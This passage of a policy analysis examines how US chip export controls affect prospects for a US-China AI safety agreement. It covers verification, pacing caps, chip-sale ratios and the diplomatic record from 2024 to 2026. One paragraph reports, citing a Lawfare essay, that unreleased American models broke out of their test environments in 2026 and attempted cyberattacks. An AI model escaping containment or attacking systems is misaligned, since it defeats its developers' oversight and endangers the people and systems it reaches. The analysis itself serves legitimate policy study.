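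*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that official safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke explains that Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls as "national security" and fear it will use "AI safety" the same way.

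The controls have probably confirmed an old suspicion more than they created a new one, though it is hard to say how much of it they caused. Calling an American proposal containment is useful in a negotiation, so state media have a reason to do it even if nobody in Beijing believes it. The Chinese strategists whom McGuire cites also distrust arms control because of what they think it did to the Soviet Union, which collapsed three decades before the first chip rule. Even so, a Chinese official who wanted to defend an American safety proposal as sincere would have to explain why the controls weren't evidence against it.

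### A cap that fixes China's place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) says that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. Salib also concludes that Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal, so not everyone who holds this view wants less pressure on China.

American officials have given Beijing reason to think they intend to keep China in second place. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects their remarks from around the May summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it."

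Whether a cap would keep China behind depends on what it limits. If the two countries agreed on a maximum size for training runs, American companies, being ahead, would reach it first and have to stop, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it too. That would help China catch up, unless the negotiators set the maximum below the size of runs American companies had already completed. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would instead preserve an American advantage, which Parrack estimates at about nine to one.

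Export controls would make the first kind of agreement more like the second. A Chinese lab might be able to train a model as large as any American one, but it would have fewer chips left for experiments and customers, and it could not buy more. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want to know whether the controls would end when the cap began. During McGuire's pressure campaign, American diplomats would refuse to discuss this.

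### What inspectors might pass on

Verification would give American officials detailed information about an industry they are trying to slow down. The officials have repeatedly revised the chip controls after learning how Chinese companies were getting around them. A registry that tracked Chinese-made chips from the factory would show how many SMIC was producing, how fast production was growing and which companies got the chips. If a memory shortage was limiting production, Washington would know that tighter controls on memory would do the most damage.

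Reciprocal inspection would not correct this imbalance. Beijing also restricts exports, notably of rare earths and other critical minerals, but knowing how many chips are in a Virginia data center would not help it much in targeting those restrictions. Devices that release only a verdict, as Harack and colleagues propose, could conceal what Chinese chips were computing but not how many there were, since each side would have to declare that number.

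No Chinese official seems to have made this objection in public, so it rests mostly on reasoning. The nearest evidence is in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), which reports that former US officials see safety talks as a source of valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may reassure Americans who doubt the value of talking, but it is also what a suspicious Chinese official would expect, and the talks do not involve inspectors.

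A related fear has already affected trade. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the American requirement to test H200s in the United States before export increased Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors. American monitoring devices in Chinese data centers would raise the same concern.

Cai sees room for the two countries to develop common methods of testing models, provided that the work does not involve commercial secrets or core technologies. Cai said in the interview with Guancha.cn that he does not expect advanced chips, training data or core model capabilities to become major areas of cooperation soon. Under a pacing agreement, inspectors would need to count the chips and, if they reran part of a training run, give the training data to a trusted computer. Cai's limits would therefore rule out most of what verification requires.

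### Whether the controls weaken Chinese supporters of cooperation

Critics also suspect that each new American rule discredits the people in Beijing who argue for working with Washington. Xiao, the Tsinghua critic of Anthropic, comes close to this claim in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), writing that safety cooperation becomes "politically difficult" if governments interpret every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss. But Xiao is mainly addressing Washington, and does not name any Chinese official who lost an argument or a post because of export controls. Nobody else seems to have documented such a case either, though Chinese officials rarely argue with each other in public, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence against the claim.

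In any case, Chinese interest in AI safety has grown while the controls have been in force. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, points to a recent report on frontier risks by a committee affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. The report uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments.

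Mallaby got a similar impression on an eight-day book tour of China in 2026. His friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference to safety, but in about 30 conversations people kept bringing it up before he did. It also came up at a dinner whose guests included a university president who was advising China's annual political meetings on AI. Mallaby's translator told him not to make too much of this, because there was "an elite conversation" but little willingness in the Communist Party to do anything except accelerate. Mallaby repeats the warning in The Wire China and agrees that his trip was not a survey.

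There is better evidence that the dispute over chips has affected who meets and what they discuss. Like McGuire, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says China came to the 2024 Geneva talks wanting the controls lifted. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that American blacklists have made it harder for some leading Chinese AI organizations to attend international conferences. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that a few months after Geneva, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. That decision was separate from the controls, and American officials could invite China to the next meeting without selling it any chips.

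### Mallaby's proposal

Mallaby would begin talks with the controls in place, and would consider loosening or removing them if that were needed to get a safety agreement.

The agreement Mallaby describes to The Wire China is aimed mainly at criminals and terrorists. He thinks deterrence can manage the rivalry between the United States and China, as it did between Washington and Moscow, perhaps with some limits on each side's AI. For everyone else, he wants something like the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Each government would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the models' weights. He expects the rest of the world to follow because no third country has a complete set of its own AI technology. He accepts that Beijing might cheat, but points out that Washington made deals with Moscow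 even after Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba.

He thinks little would be lost because the controls have achieved so little. He began to doubt them in early 2025, when DeepSeek released an impressive model after more than two years of restrictions, and in 2026 he estimated that China was about six months behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations debate, he argued that how quickly a country puts AI to work in its economy and armed forces may matter more than a six-month gap.

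McGuire answered that the controls hurt China more as frontier models need more chips, and that no advantage in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. If he is right, Mallaby would be offering to trade away the controls just as they became more valuable. Both men were partly forecasting. They agreed that China was only months behind but disagreed about whether the gap would grow.

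Under the proposal, negotiators would also struggle to define what they were forbidding, a point Mallaby credits to the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith. A nuclear weapon looks different from a power reactor, but the same AI model can have both harmless and dangerous uses.

Mallaby's agreement would also need much less inspection than a cap on training. If a Chinese company published the weights of a forbidden model, American officials could find them online without entering a data center. Checking whether Chinese regulators had reviewed a model properly would be harder, but would not require counting every chip in the country. So even if Beijing accepted Mallaby's trade, we would not know whether it would accept the access that a pacing agreement needs.

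In The Cairo Review, Triolo suggests a smaller concession. He proposes talks between the two governments on the most advanced AI, during which Washington could build confidence by relaxing controls on some technologies, such as the hardware for inference (running a trained model). The Trump administration later went further by offering H200 chips, although the offer was not part of any safety negotiation.

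### H200 sales as a test of sincerity

An analysis by three research assistants at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance calls chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in their talks on AI. The analysis is not a statement of Chinese policy. The test probably appeals to them because both sides can see whether chips arrive, whereas nobody can tell at the time whether a promise about safety is sincere.

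As of May 25, the date of the analysis, Washington had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s each to about ten Chinese companies, or some 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none. The researchers saw the approvals as a compromise rather than goodwill, made by a government that did not want to lose the Chinese market or give China a stable supply of computing power. They objected to the revenue payments and to testing by only one side, and wrote that China was willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

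Each government can say the other failed the test. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The researchers replied that he risked mistaking effect for cause, since American conditions had made the purchases unattractive. Yet they acknowledged that Beijing had strategic reasons for caution and did not want critical infrastructure to depend on a foreign supply it considered insecure.

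MacCarthy goes further, arguing that Beijing would rather live with weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on American ones. If so, a refusal to buy H200s reflects China's industrial policy and is very weak evidence about its sincerity on safety. Relief from the controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Mallaby assumes.

### Whether the diplomatic cost is already paid

Some defenders of the chip controls accept that the policy harmed relations, but argue that the harm is already done. If Washington eased the controls now, they say, Beijing would not forgive the four years they were in force, and it would gain the advantage the United States had secured. They think the United States should give up the controls only as part of an agreement, just as a country should give up its weapons as part of a treaty and not beforehand. They also consider the controls ordinary, since governments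 often refuse to sell rivals sensitive technology such as fighter jets.

Critics reply that an agreement takes trust as well as leverage, and that the United States has plenty of leverage without the controls. A government that rescinds a harmful act regains some of the trust it lost, though not all. When President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, asset prices fell, and they partly recovered after he partly reversed himself, even though he might have changed his mind again. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 Washington was granting China permanent normal trade relations. The critics also reject the comparison with fighter jets because they think chips are more like oil or steel, which have mostly civilian uses, and countries regard an oil embargo as a hostile act.

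Neither of the critics' examples proves much. Investors could have bid prices up again because they expected lower tariffs, without trusting Trump any more than before. The recovery from the Korean War took almost half a century and began when both countries feared the Soviet Union. Nobody negotiating over AI expects to have that long.

The H200 offer is a closer comparison, and it seems to favor the defenders, because Washington eased a rule and the Fudan researchers still saw the move as self-interested. But the offer came with a 25 percent charge and American testing, and the president could withdraw it at any time. China might respond differently to a lasting concession made as part of a safety agreement. If Congress wrote the restrictions into law, such a concession would be harder to offer.

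Defenders argue that the existing controls have already done their diplomatic damage. That would be a reason to keep them, but it does not justify the new controls some defenders want. The November rule on remote access gave Beijing a new grievance, and the bills before Congress would add more. McGuire's maximum pressure campaign would do further damage for as long as it lasted.

The controls may do little harm to ordinary diplomacy. MacCarthy, who calls them "a policy of the past," nevertheless expected the safety dialogue to continue in November while Washington tightened them. But talking carries little risk for Beijing, which can stop whenever it objects to a new rule. Inspections are riskier because Washington would keep what the inspectors had learned even if Beijing expelled them.

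## Proposals to trade the controls, and proposals to keep them out of the talks

If the controls make Beijing wary of inspectors, American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions. Or they could agree with Beijing to discuss only safety and leave the chip dispute to other officials. Both ideas had serious advocates in 2026, some of whom trust Beijing no more than McGuire does.

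### Throttling for pacing

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a mutual agreement to slow down American and Chinese laboratories in an October 2026 Lawfare essay subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing." They want both sides to slow down because they expect China to refuse permanent second place. They argue that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get Beijing to sign. Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, since the United States could still do more to limit smuggling, licensed sales and exports of chipmaking machines.

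Mallaby would consider loosening existing controls. Threatening further restrictions requires a smaller concession from Washington at the start, because the government allows no additional chip exports and can still impose the restrictions if the deal fails.

Chinese commentary gives some support to the premise about second place. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw American calls for a slowdown and refusals to stop as two ways of preserving the American lead. Their view fits Amodei's plan, which would slow American companies only as far as their lead allowed.

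An earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), uses a ten-mile footrace to explain why a country might prefer a truce to a chance of winning. The winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, may sensibly run, but two runners who start level would do better to cancel the race. Similarly, a country should race only if pW + (1 − p)L > S, where p is its chance of winning, W is the value of winning, L is the value of losing and S is the value of leaving things as they are. If losing means ruin, p has to be very close to 1 to justify racing.

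They also consider that each step ahead might be worth more than the one before. An AI 5 percent better than the rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, while one 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. In that case, a country gains least from racing when the two are level, since the first steps are worth little and the rival can match them.

This reasoning complicates the threat of throttling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, estimates that strictly enforcing controls against smuggling and remote access, and ending H200 licenses, would double the compute gap in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If China's own chip production then grew slowly, the gap would reach 17:1 by 2030. With a lead that large, the United States would have little reason to stop racing. Beijing would have to believe that Washington preferred the deal to the lead it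 would gain by carrying out its threat.

The October essay opens with incidents from 2026 in which unreleased American models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. These incidents suggest that the winner may lose control of its own AI. If so, W is smaller than it looked in 2025, and even a country far ahead has something to gain from a truce. But the United States would agree to one only if its leaders took the danger seriously enough to give up a large advantage.

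Washington is also losing the threat of tighter controls as a bargaining tool, because once the November rule and the bills in Congress are in force, American negotiators could only offer to lift them. Smuggling has also weakened the controls they would be threatening to tighten. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt for each H100-class chip, that would be some 1.5 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that draw more power. Epoch AI estimates that China owns 1.12 million frontier chips in total.

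In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a larger offer to China, a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. They returned to the idea a month later in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time and neither would have to fear a sudden change in the balance of power. Each would still worry that the other was racing in secret, but the essay on DeepSeek argues that they would need to watch only for models better than the joint laboratory's, which would require a very large and conspicuous cluster. Better algorithms would not change this much, because a developer using them could still do more with a larger cluster.

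This is a good argument about the balance of power, which depends on who has the best model, but it is less reassuring about accidents and terrorism. A second-best model trained on a cluster too small to notice could still escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen.

### Selling chips by ratio

Washington has already traded access to chips, though for money. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts that Trump first wanted 20 percent of the revenue from certain chip sales to China and settled for 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, he did not seem to have received anything from China in return, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary. He had won a trade truce from Xi six weeks earlier without offering any chips.

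In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Phillips-Robins and Tan assume that the administration will sell chips and ask how it could do so without giving away the American advantage. They would peg the quality of exported chips to the best that China makes in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from American progress in chip design. The H200 would fail this test because it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

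They would also cap the number of chips to hold a fixed ratio of American to Chinese computing power. They put the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest a target of about 8 or 9 to 1. The January rule is much looser, because it lets China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Suppose American firms have ten units of computing power and Chinese firms have one, and American firms then buy ten more. If Chinese firms could buy half as much, they would have six units to the Americans' twenty, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. With the ratio held at 9 to 1, they could have only 2.2 units, including any chips they made themselves or smuggled in.

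Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version. The United States would approve sales only while its data centers had at least ten times as much computing power as China's.

Neither version involves asking Beijing for a safety commitment. Phillips-Robins and Tan want to keep some Chinese developers on American hardware, which is both a commercial and a strategic aim. If offered in a negotiation, a fixed ratio would put in writing the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

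It would also require knowing the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which nobody does. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it could make about 800,000. Estimates of the ratio also vary with what the analyst counts. Parrack's is nine to one. Rhodium's baseline for 2027 is six to one, partly because it compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. An eight to one rule would permit sales on Parrack's estimate and forbid them on Rhodium's.

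A registry of both countries' chips would supply the missing number, and Washington could conceivably offer a more generous ratio if China declared its stock. But tying exports to the ratio would give China a reason to underreport. Each Huawei chip it hid would make the ratio look more favorable to the United States and so allow the sale of another American chip. Inspectors would have to search harder for undeclared chips than if exports did not depend on the count.

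*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects instead that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match American capabilities. On this view, China could keep within a 9 to 1 ratio and still train a frontier model if it diverted chips from its other domestic users.

### Whether Washington could take chips back

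An H200 in a Chinese data center would keep working if an agreement collapsed. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that chips last several years, and that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the 2023 rules. The United States could stop sending spare parts or software updates, but it has no practical way to take the chips back.

Supporters of an exchange can reply that Washington would not need to recover chips already sold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive, so a country that loses access to future supplies soon falls behind the frontier. This is a reasonable argument about companies planning for the next ten years, but it is weaker against a government that plans to break the agreement and could stockpile chips first. Chinese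 companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026, far more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the frontier chips China owns.

Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips that have been sold. Rhodium examines a scenario in which Trump makes a deal that sends Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies, while the government closes the unregulated routes. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, and it knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, which is much of what an inspector would need to enforce a cap on training. But the United States would lose some of its lead in computing power, which Rhodium estimates would fall from a peak of 7 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 by 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

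Beijing may not want access on those terms, given its reluctance to depend on foreign chips. The Carnegie commentary on the H200 reported signals that the Chinese government would make companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill only the gaps. Because Washington could switch the service off, offering it would give Washington the most leverage but would probably appeal to Beijing the least.

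The United States could instead trade access to American models. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China receives the previous generation of models, or a share of the economic gains, as part of an agreement. American companies could revoke access to a model they hosted themselves, but Chinese laboratories might already have distilled it.

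### Whether anyone could check the promise

In exchange, China would make a promise about safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, doubts that Washington could enforce it. NIPP (2026) argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. Trade agreements are an imperfect guide, because a government that controls chip shipments can stop them without winning a case before a trade panel. Earlier deals that traded access for restraint, including those over Chinese missile exports, are closer precedents.

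How much enforcement matters depends on what Beijing promises. If Chinese laboratories promised to publish safety evaluations, anyone could see whether they had, though not whether the evaluations were honest. But a pacing agreement needs a promise to limit the size of training runs, and Harack and colleagues think that tools to verify this are about five years away. If Washington sold chips in return for such a promise today, China would get the chips immediately, and the United States would have no reliable way to check whether China was keeping it.

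The exchange looks better if Washington sells chips in return for access rather than restraint. American officials would know on the first day whether Beijing had admitted their inspectors or installed a monitoring device, and they could hold the next shipment until it did. China could not take back what the inspectors had already seen, just as Washington could not take back the chips, so both governments would have a reason to go in small steps.

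Selling chips could also make verification a little easier. A licensed H200 passes through an American laboratory on its way to China, and the exporter has to certify who is buying it. Nobody outside China has a comparable record for a Huawei chip. If American sales replaced some Chinese production, inspectors would start with better records of China's chips. But if the sales only added to that production, as Beijing's policy on foreign chips suggests they would, the advantage would be small and inspectors would have more chips to track.

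### Beall's competition floor

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now the president of the AI Policy Network, proposes what he calls a competition floor in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall during the May 2026 summit. Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. Below it, the U.S. and Chinese governments would coordinate on the dangers of AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control.

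Beall had just met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. He writes that they complained each time about export controls first, then restrictions on remote access, then blacklists of companies. After that they asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall takes this as a sign that pressure is working. It would also fit the view that Chinese officials use safety talks to try to get the controls loosened, and a visitor hearing prepared remarks could not easily tell which was true. When he mentioned to one counterpart that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

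Beall thinks the 2024 talks in Geneva produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some because it controls what China needs to reach the frontier. But he does not offer to relax any of the controls. If they will tighten whether or not Beijing cooperates, they give Beijing no reason to cooperate. In his account, Beijing would negotiate because of the shared danger, which would exist even without the controls.

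The deal consists only of one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the risk and an official on each side with authority to work on it. Beall wants that arrangement to last whatever else happens between the two countries, so his position is closer to that of people who would keep chips out of the talks.

### Talks about testing alone

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says this most plainly. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), he says that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

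Singer thinks narrower talks have become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for them, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer would start with how to test models, including how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He would have the US government consult American developers throughout, so that officials don't give away secrets by accident.

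MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, accept much of this agenda and add that the talks should not be a negotiation. Each government would describe how it identifies and reduces a given risk, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The paper calls this approach "parallel", a word borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The talks would exclude export controls, restrictions on open-source models and Chinese access to the best American models. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

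MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as their model. Washington and Beijing negotiated when and how to announce it, but MacCarthy and Schonander think each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have followed it anyway.

Leaving the controls out protects the talks from an argument that neither delegation can settle. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the drift into trade at Geneva on mismatched delegations, and want senior officials and specialists on both sides next time. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, an assurance to Beijing that McGuire would not give. Thorbecke agrees that the talks should be insulated from the economic contest. She would judge them by whether each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an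 excuse for recklessness.

### From testing to verification

Testing a model shows how it behaves, but not whether the same laboratory is training a stronger one in another building. To address this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, track AI chips and check their use. Officials who spent five years comparing red teams would know each other better, but they might never discuss these measures.

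MacCarthy and Schonander would not mind, since they do not want a treaty or even shared norms. But their parallel method suits only precautions that each government would take on its own, and slowing down is not one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If American restraint depends on Chinese restraint, American officials will want proof that China is slowing down, and a discussion of testing will not provide any.

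The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, tried to move the talks from one subject to the other without involving export controls. It proposed that the September talks aim for an emergency channel, a regular working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents. It also wanted the governments to define which AI dangers were genuine security threats that would require them to slow down. Talks about testing would help a later agreement most by helping to settle that definition, because the parties need to know what they are trying to prevent before they can decide what to monitor.

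The wording came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked Washington to distinguish genuine threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would bind American companies too, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, for example, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But these are checks under American law, and Chinese officials would learn only what the auditors and courts made public, much less than they would learn from mutual verification.

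The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, goes further toward verification. In a 2026 report, it recommends that the two governments discuss which verification technologies they would use and whether they would audit each other or have a third party do it. The answers would guide the devices that each country develops at home. The governments would also draw up common guidelines for managing AI that automates AI research. For the United States, IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, along with test hardware, prize competitions and, eventually, a fully verifiable data center.

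So negotiators can discuss how to monitor chips and leave export controls to other officials. They could begin without either government admitting an inspector or trusting the other. IFP would also include other countries' AI institutes in the technical work, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in those countries.

Like McGuire, IFP would tighten the controls at the same time, partly for leverage in international negotiations. It thinks the American advantage in computing power could grow from about 10 to 1 to well over 100 to 1. But it also says training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the chips and the same algorithms could train the equivalent of today's best American model in about a year. IFP concludes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and that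 Washington should prepare for cooperation while it is ahead.

Chinese officials would find other parts of the report less welcome. IFP wants the Commerce Department to keep a registry of American chips, which it says would support both verification and intelligence collection. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without anyone's consent. These precautions make sense for a government that expects cheating, but they give grounds for the fear that information gathered for safety will help Washington target its next restrictions.

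Some Chinese commentators already expect this. In September, the business site Huxiu republished an essay, *Behind America's AI Slowdown Debate, Another Trap for China* (2026), which warned that a joint slowdown based on model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification could turn American industry standards into international rules and limit China's room to catch up. The essay also warned that if China refused to join, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety. It is commentary rather than policy, but it suggests that negotiators could avoid discussing export controls while engineers compared devices, but would have trouble doing so once someone proposed installing a device in a Chinese data center.

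The same scenario that would give China older American models suggests that most inspections might take place in the United States. In it, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company has built a system that can do almost all remote work. Beijing threatens war unless American development slows, and the two governments agree on monitoring that falls mainly on the United States because China has too few chips to need much of it. Successfully denying China chips would make that imbalance more likely. American companies and the Pentagon would then have to accept most of the inspection, and the advocates of separate talks have said little about how Washington would persuade them.

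## How Beijing has acted when chips and AI talks met, 2024 to 2026

Triolo and Mallaby expect American pressure to make Beijing less cooperative, while McGuire thinks enough pressure would make it more cooperative. Since 2024 the two governments have discussed AI several times, sometimes soon after Washington tightened the chip controls and sometimes after it eased them. If the critics of the controls are right, Beijing should have refused or delayed talks after the tightening and offered more after the easing. Beijing has clearly not followed so simple a rule, but there have been too few meetings, and much else changed between them, so the record can't settle the disagreement.

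### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, about a month after BIS had tightened the chip controls. When their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, Chinese diplomats protested against American efforts to restrict and suppress China in AI, according to Beijing's account of the meeting. The governments issued no joint statement.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, the two presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance calls the statement a milestone because observers took it as a sign that the AI talks could extend to strategic matters. Washington had not loosened its export controls to get the statement. In December BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports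 to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, but it did not disown the nuclear statement.

The second round of AI talks never took place. Beijing and the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to meet again, and it is unclear which of them was slower. The Center says the second round failed to reach the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025, but the change of president can explain at most part of this gap, the longest in the talks.

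### Backdoors, memory and rare earths in 2025

There were no official AI talks in 2025, but Beijing did react when Washington eased its chip controls. In mid-July Washington promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. Chinese officials went on to discourage companies from buying the H20.

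This dispute is poor evidence about how Beijing responds to goodwill. Washington soon attached a 15 percent charge to the sales, and Chinese regulators who wanted companies to buy from Huawei had reason to raise security fears whether or not they believed them. The dispute is more informative about verification, because the tracking that alarmed the regulator is much the same as what the Chip Security Act would require and a treaty registry could use. Beijing might still accept tracking if American chips also reported to China, but nobody had offered that.

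In August, Beijing asked Washington to loosen chip controls as part of a trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). The Financial Times, which first reported the request, said the chips were high-bandwidth memory. Beijing argued that the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, and one insider told the newspaper that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC."

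So Beijing was asking for the parts it needed to replace American chips while discouraging companies from buying the chips. That complicates the trade Mallaby has in mind. An American negotiator could offer finished chips, which Beijing wanted less, or memory, which would mean giving up a chokepoint.

That autumn the two governments came close to a wider trade war. In late September Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and each agreed to suspend his government's new measures for a year. The American controls on AI chips stayed in place. China's account of the meeting listed AI as a field for possible cooperation, but the two sides arranged no talks on it. Beijing had found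 that it could get an American export rule suspended by threatening mineral supplies, so it had less need to use AI talks as leverage.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, is the best support for the view that easing chip controls brings cooperation. Washington had approved H200 sales to Chinese companies, and the two presidents agreed to restart official talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19.

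But Beijing seems to have asked for little on chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss export controls at the Trump-Xi summit. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had. Trivium China, a research firm, concluded in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that Beijing no longer saw relief from the controls as a top priority. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also attributed the silence partly to China's push for self-sufficiency.

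Beijing was keeping out even the chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Nvidia had delivered none of the licensed H200s by the summit. *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American trade official said in July that very few had reached China and Hong Kong, and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Xi can hardly have agreed to AI talks in exchange for chips that China was blocking, and the licenses at most made the summit friendlier.

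Bessent, who spoke for the American side on AI, said instead that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. This is close to McGuire's theory, but it is also what an American official would want voters to believe, and Bessent offered no evidence for it. He described the talks as a way to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, which would not require either government to limit its own AI.

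### A summer of retaliation

BIS issued its guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign units on May 31. The next day the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary on AI cooperation with the United States. Its opening was warm, but Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reported that the offer to cooperate came with conditions.

On June 4 a commerce ministry spokesperson responded to the chip "loophole" by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and urging it to correct its mistakes, but made no threats. At the same briefing, the spokesperson welcomed a plan for both countries to cut tariffs, Xinhua reported (Huang and Xie, 2026).

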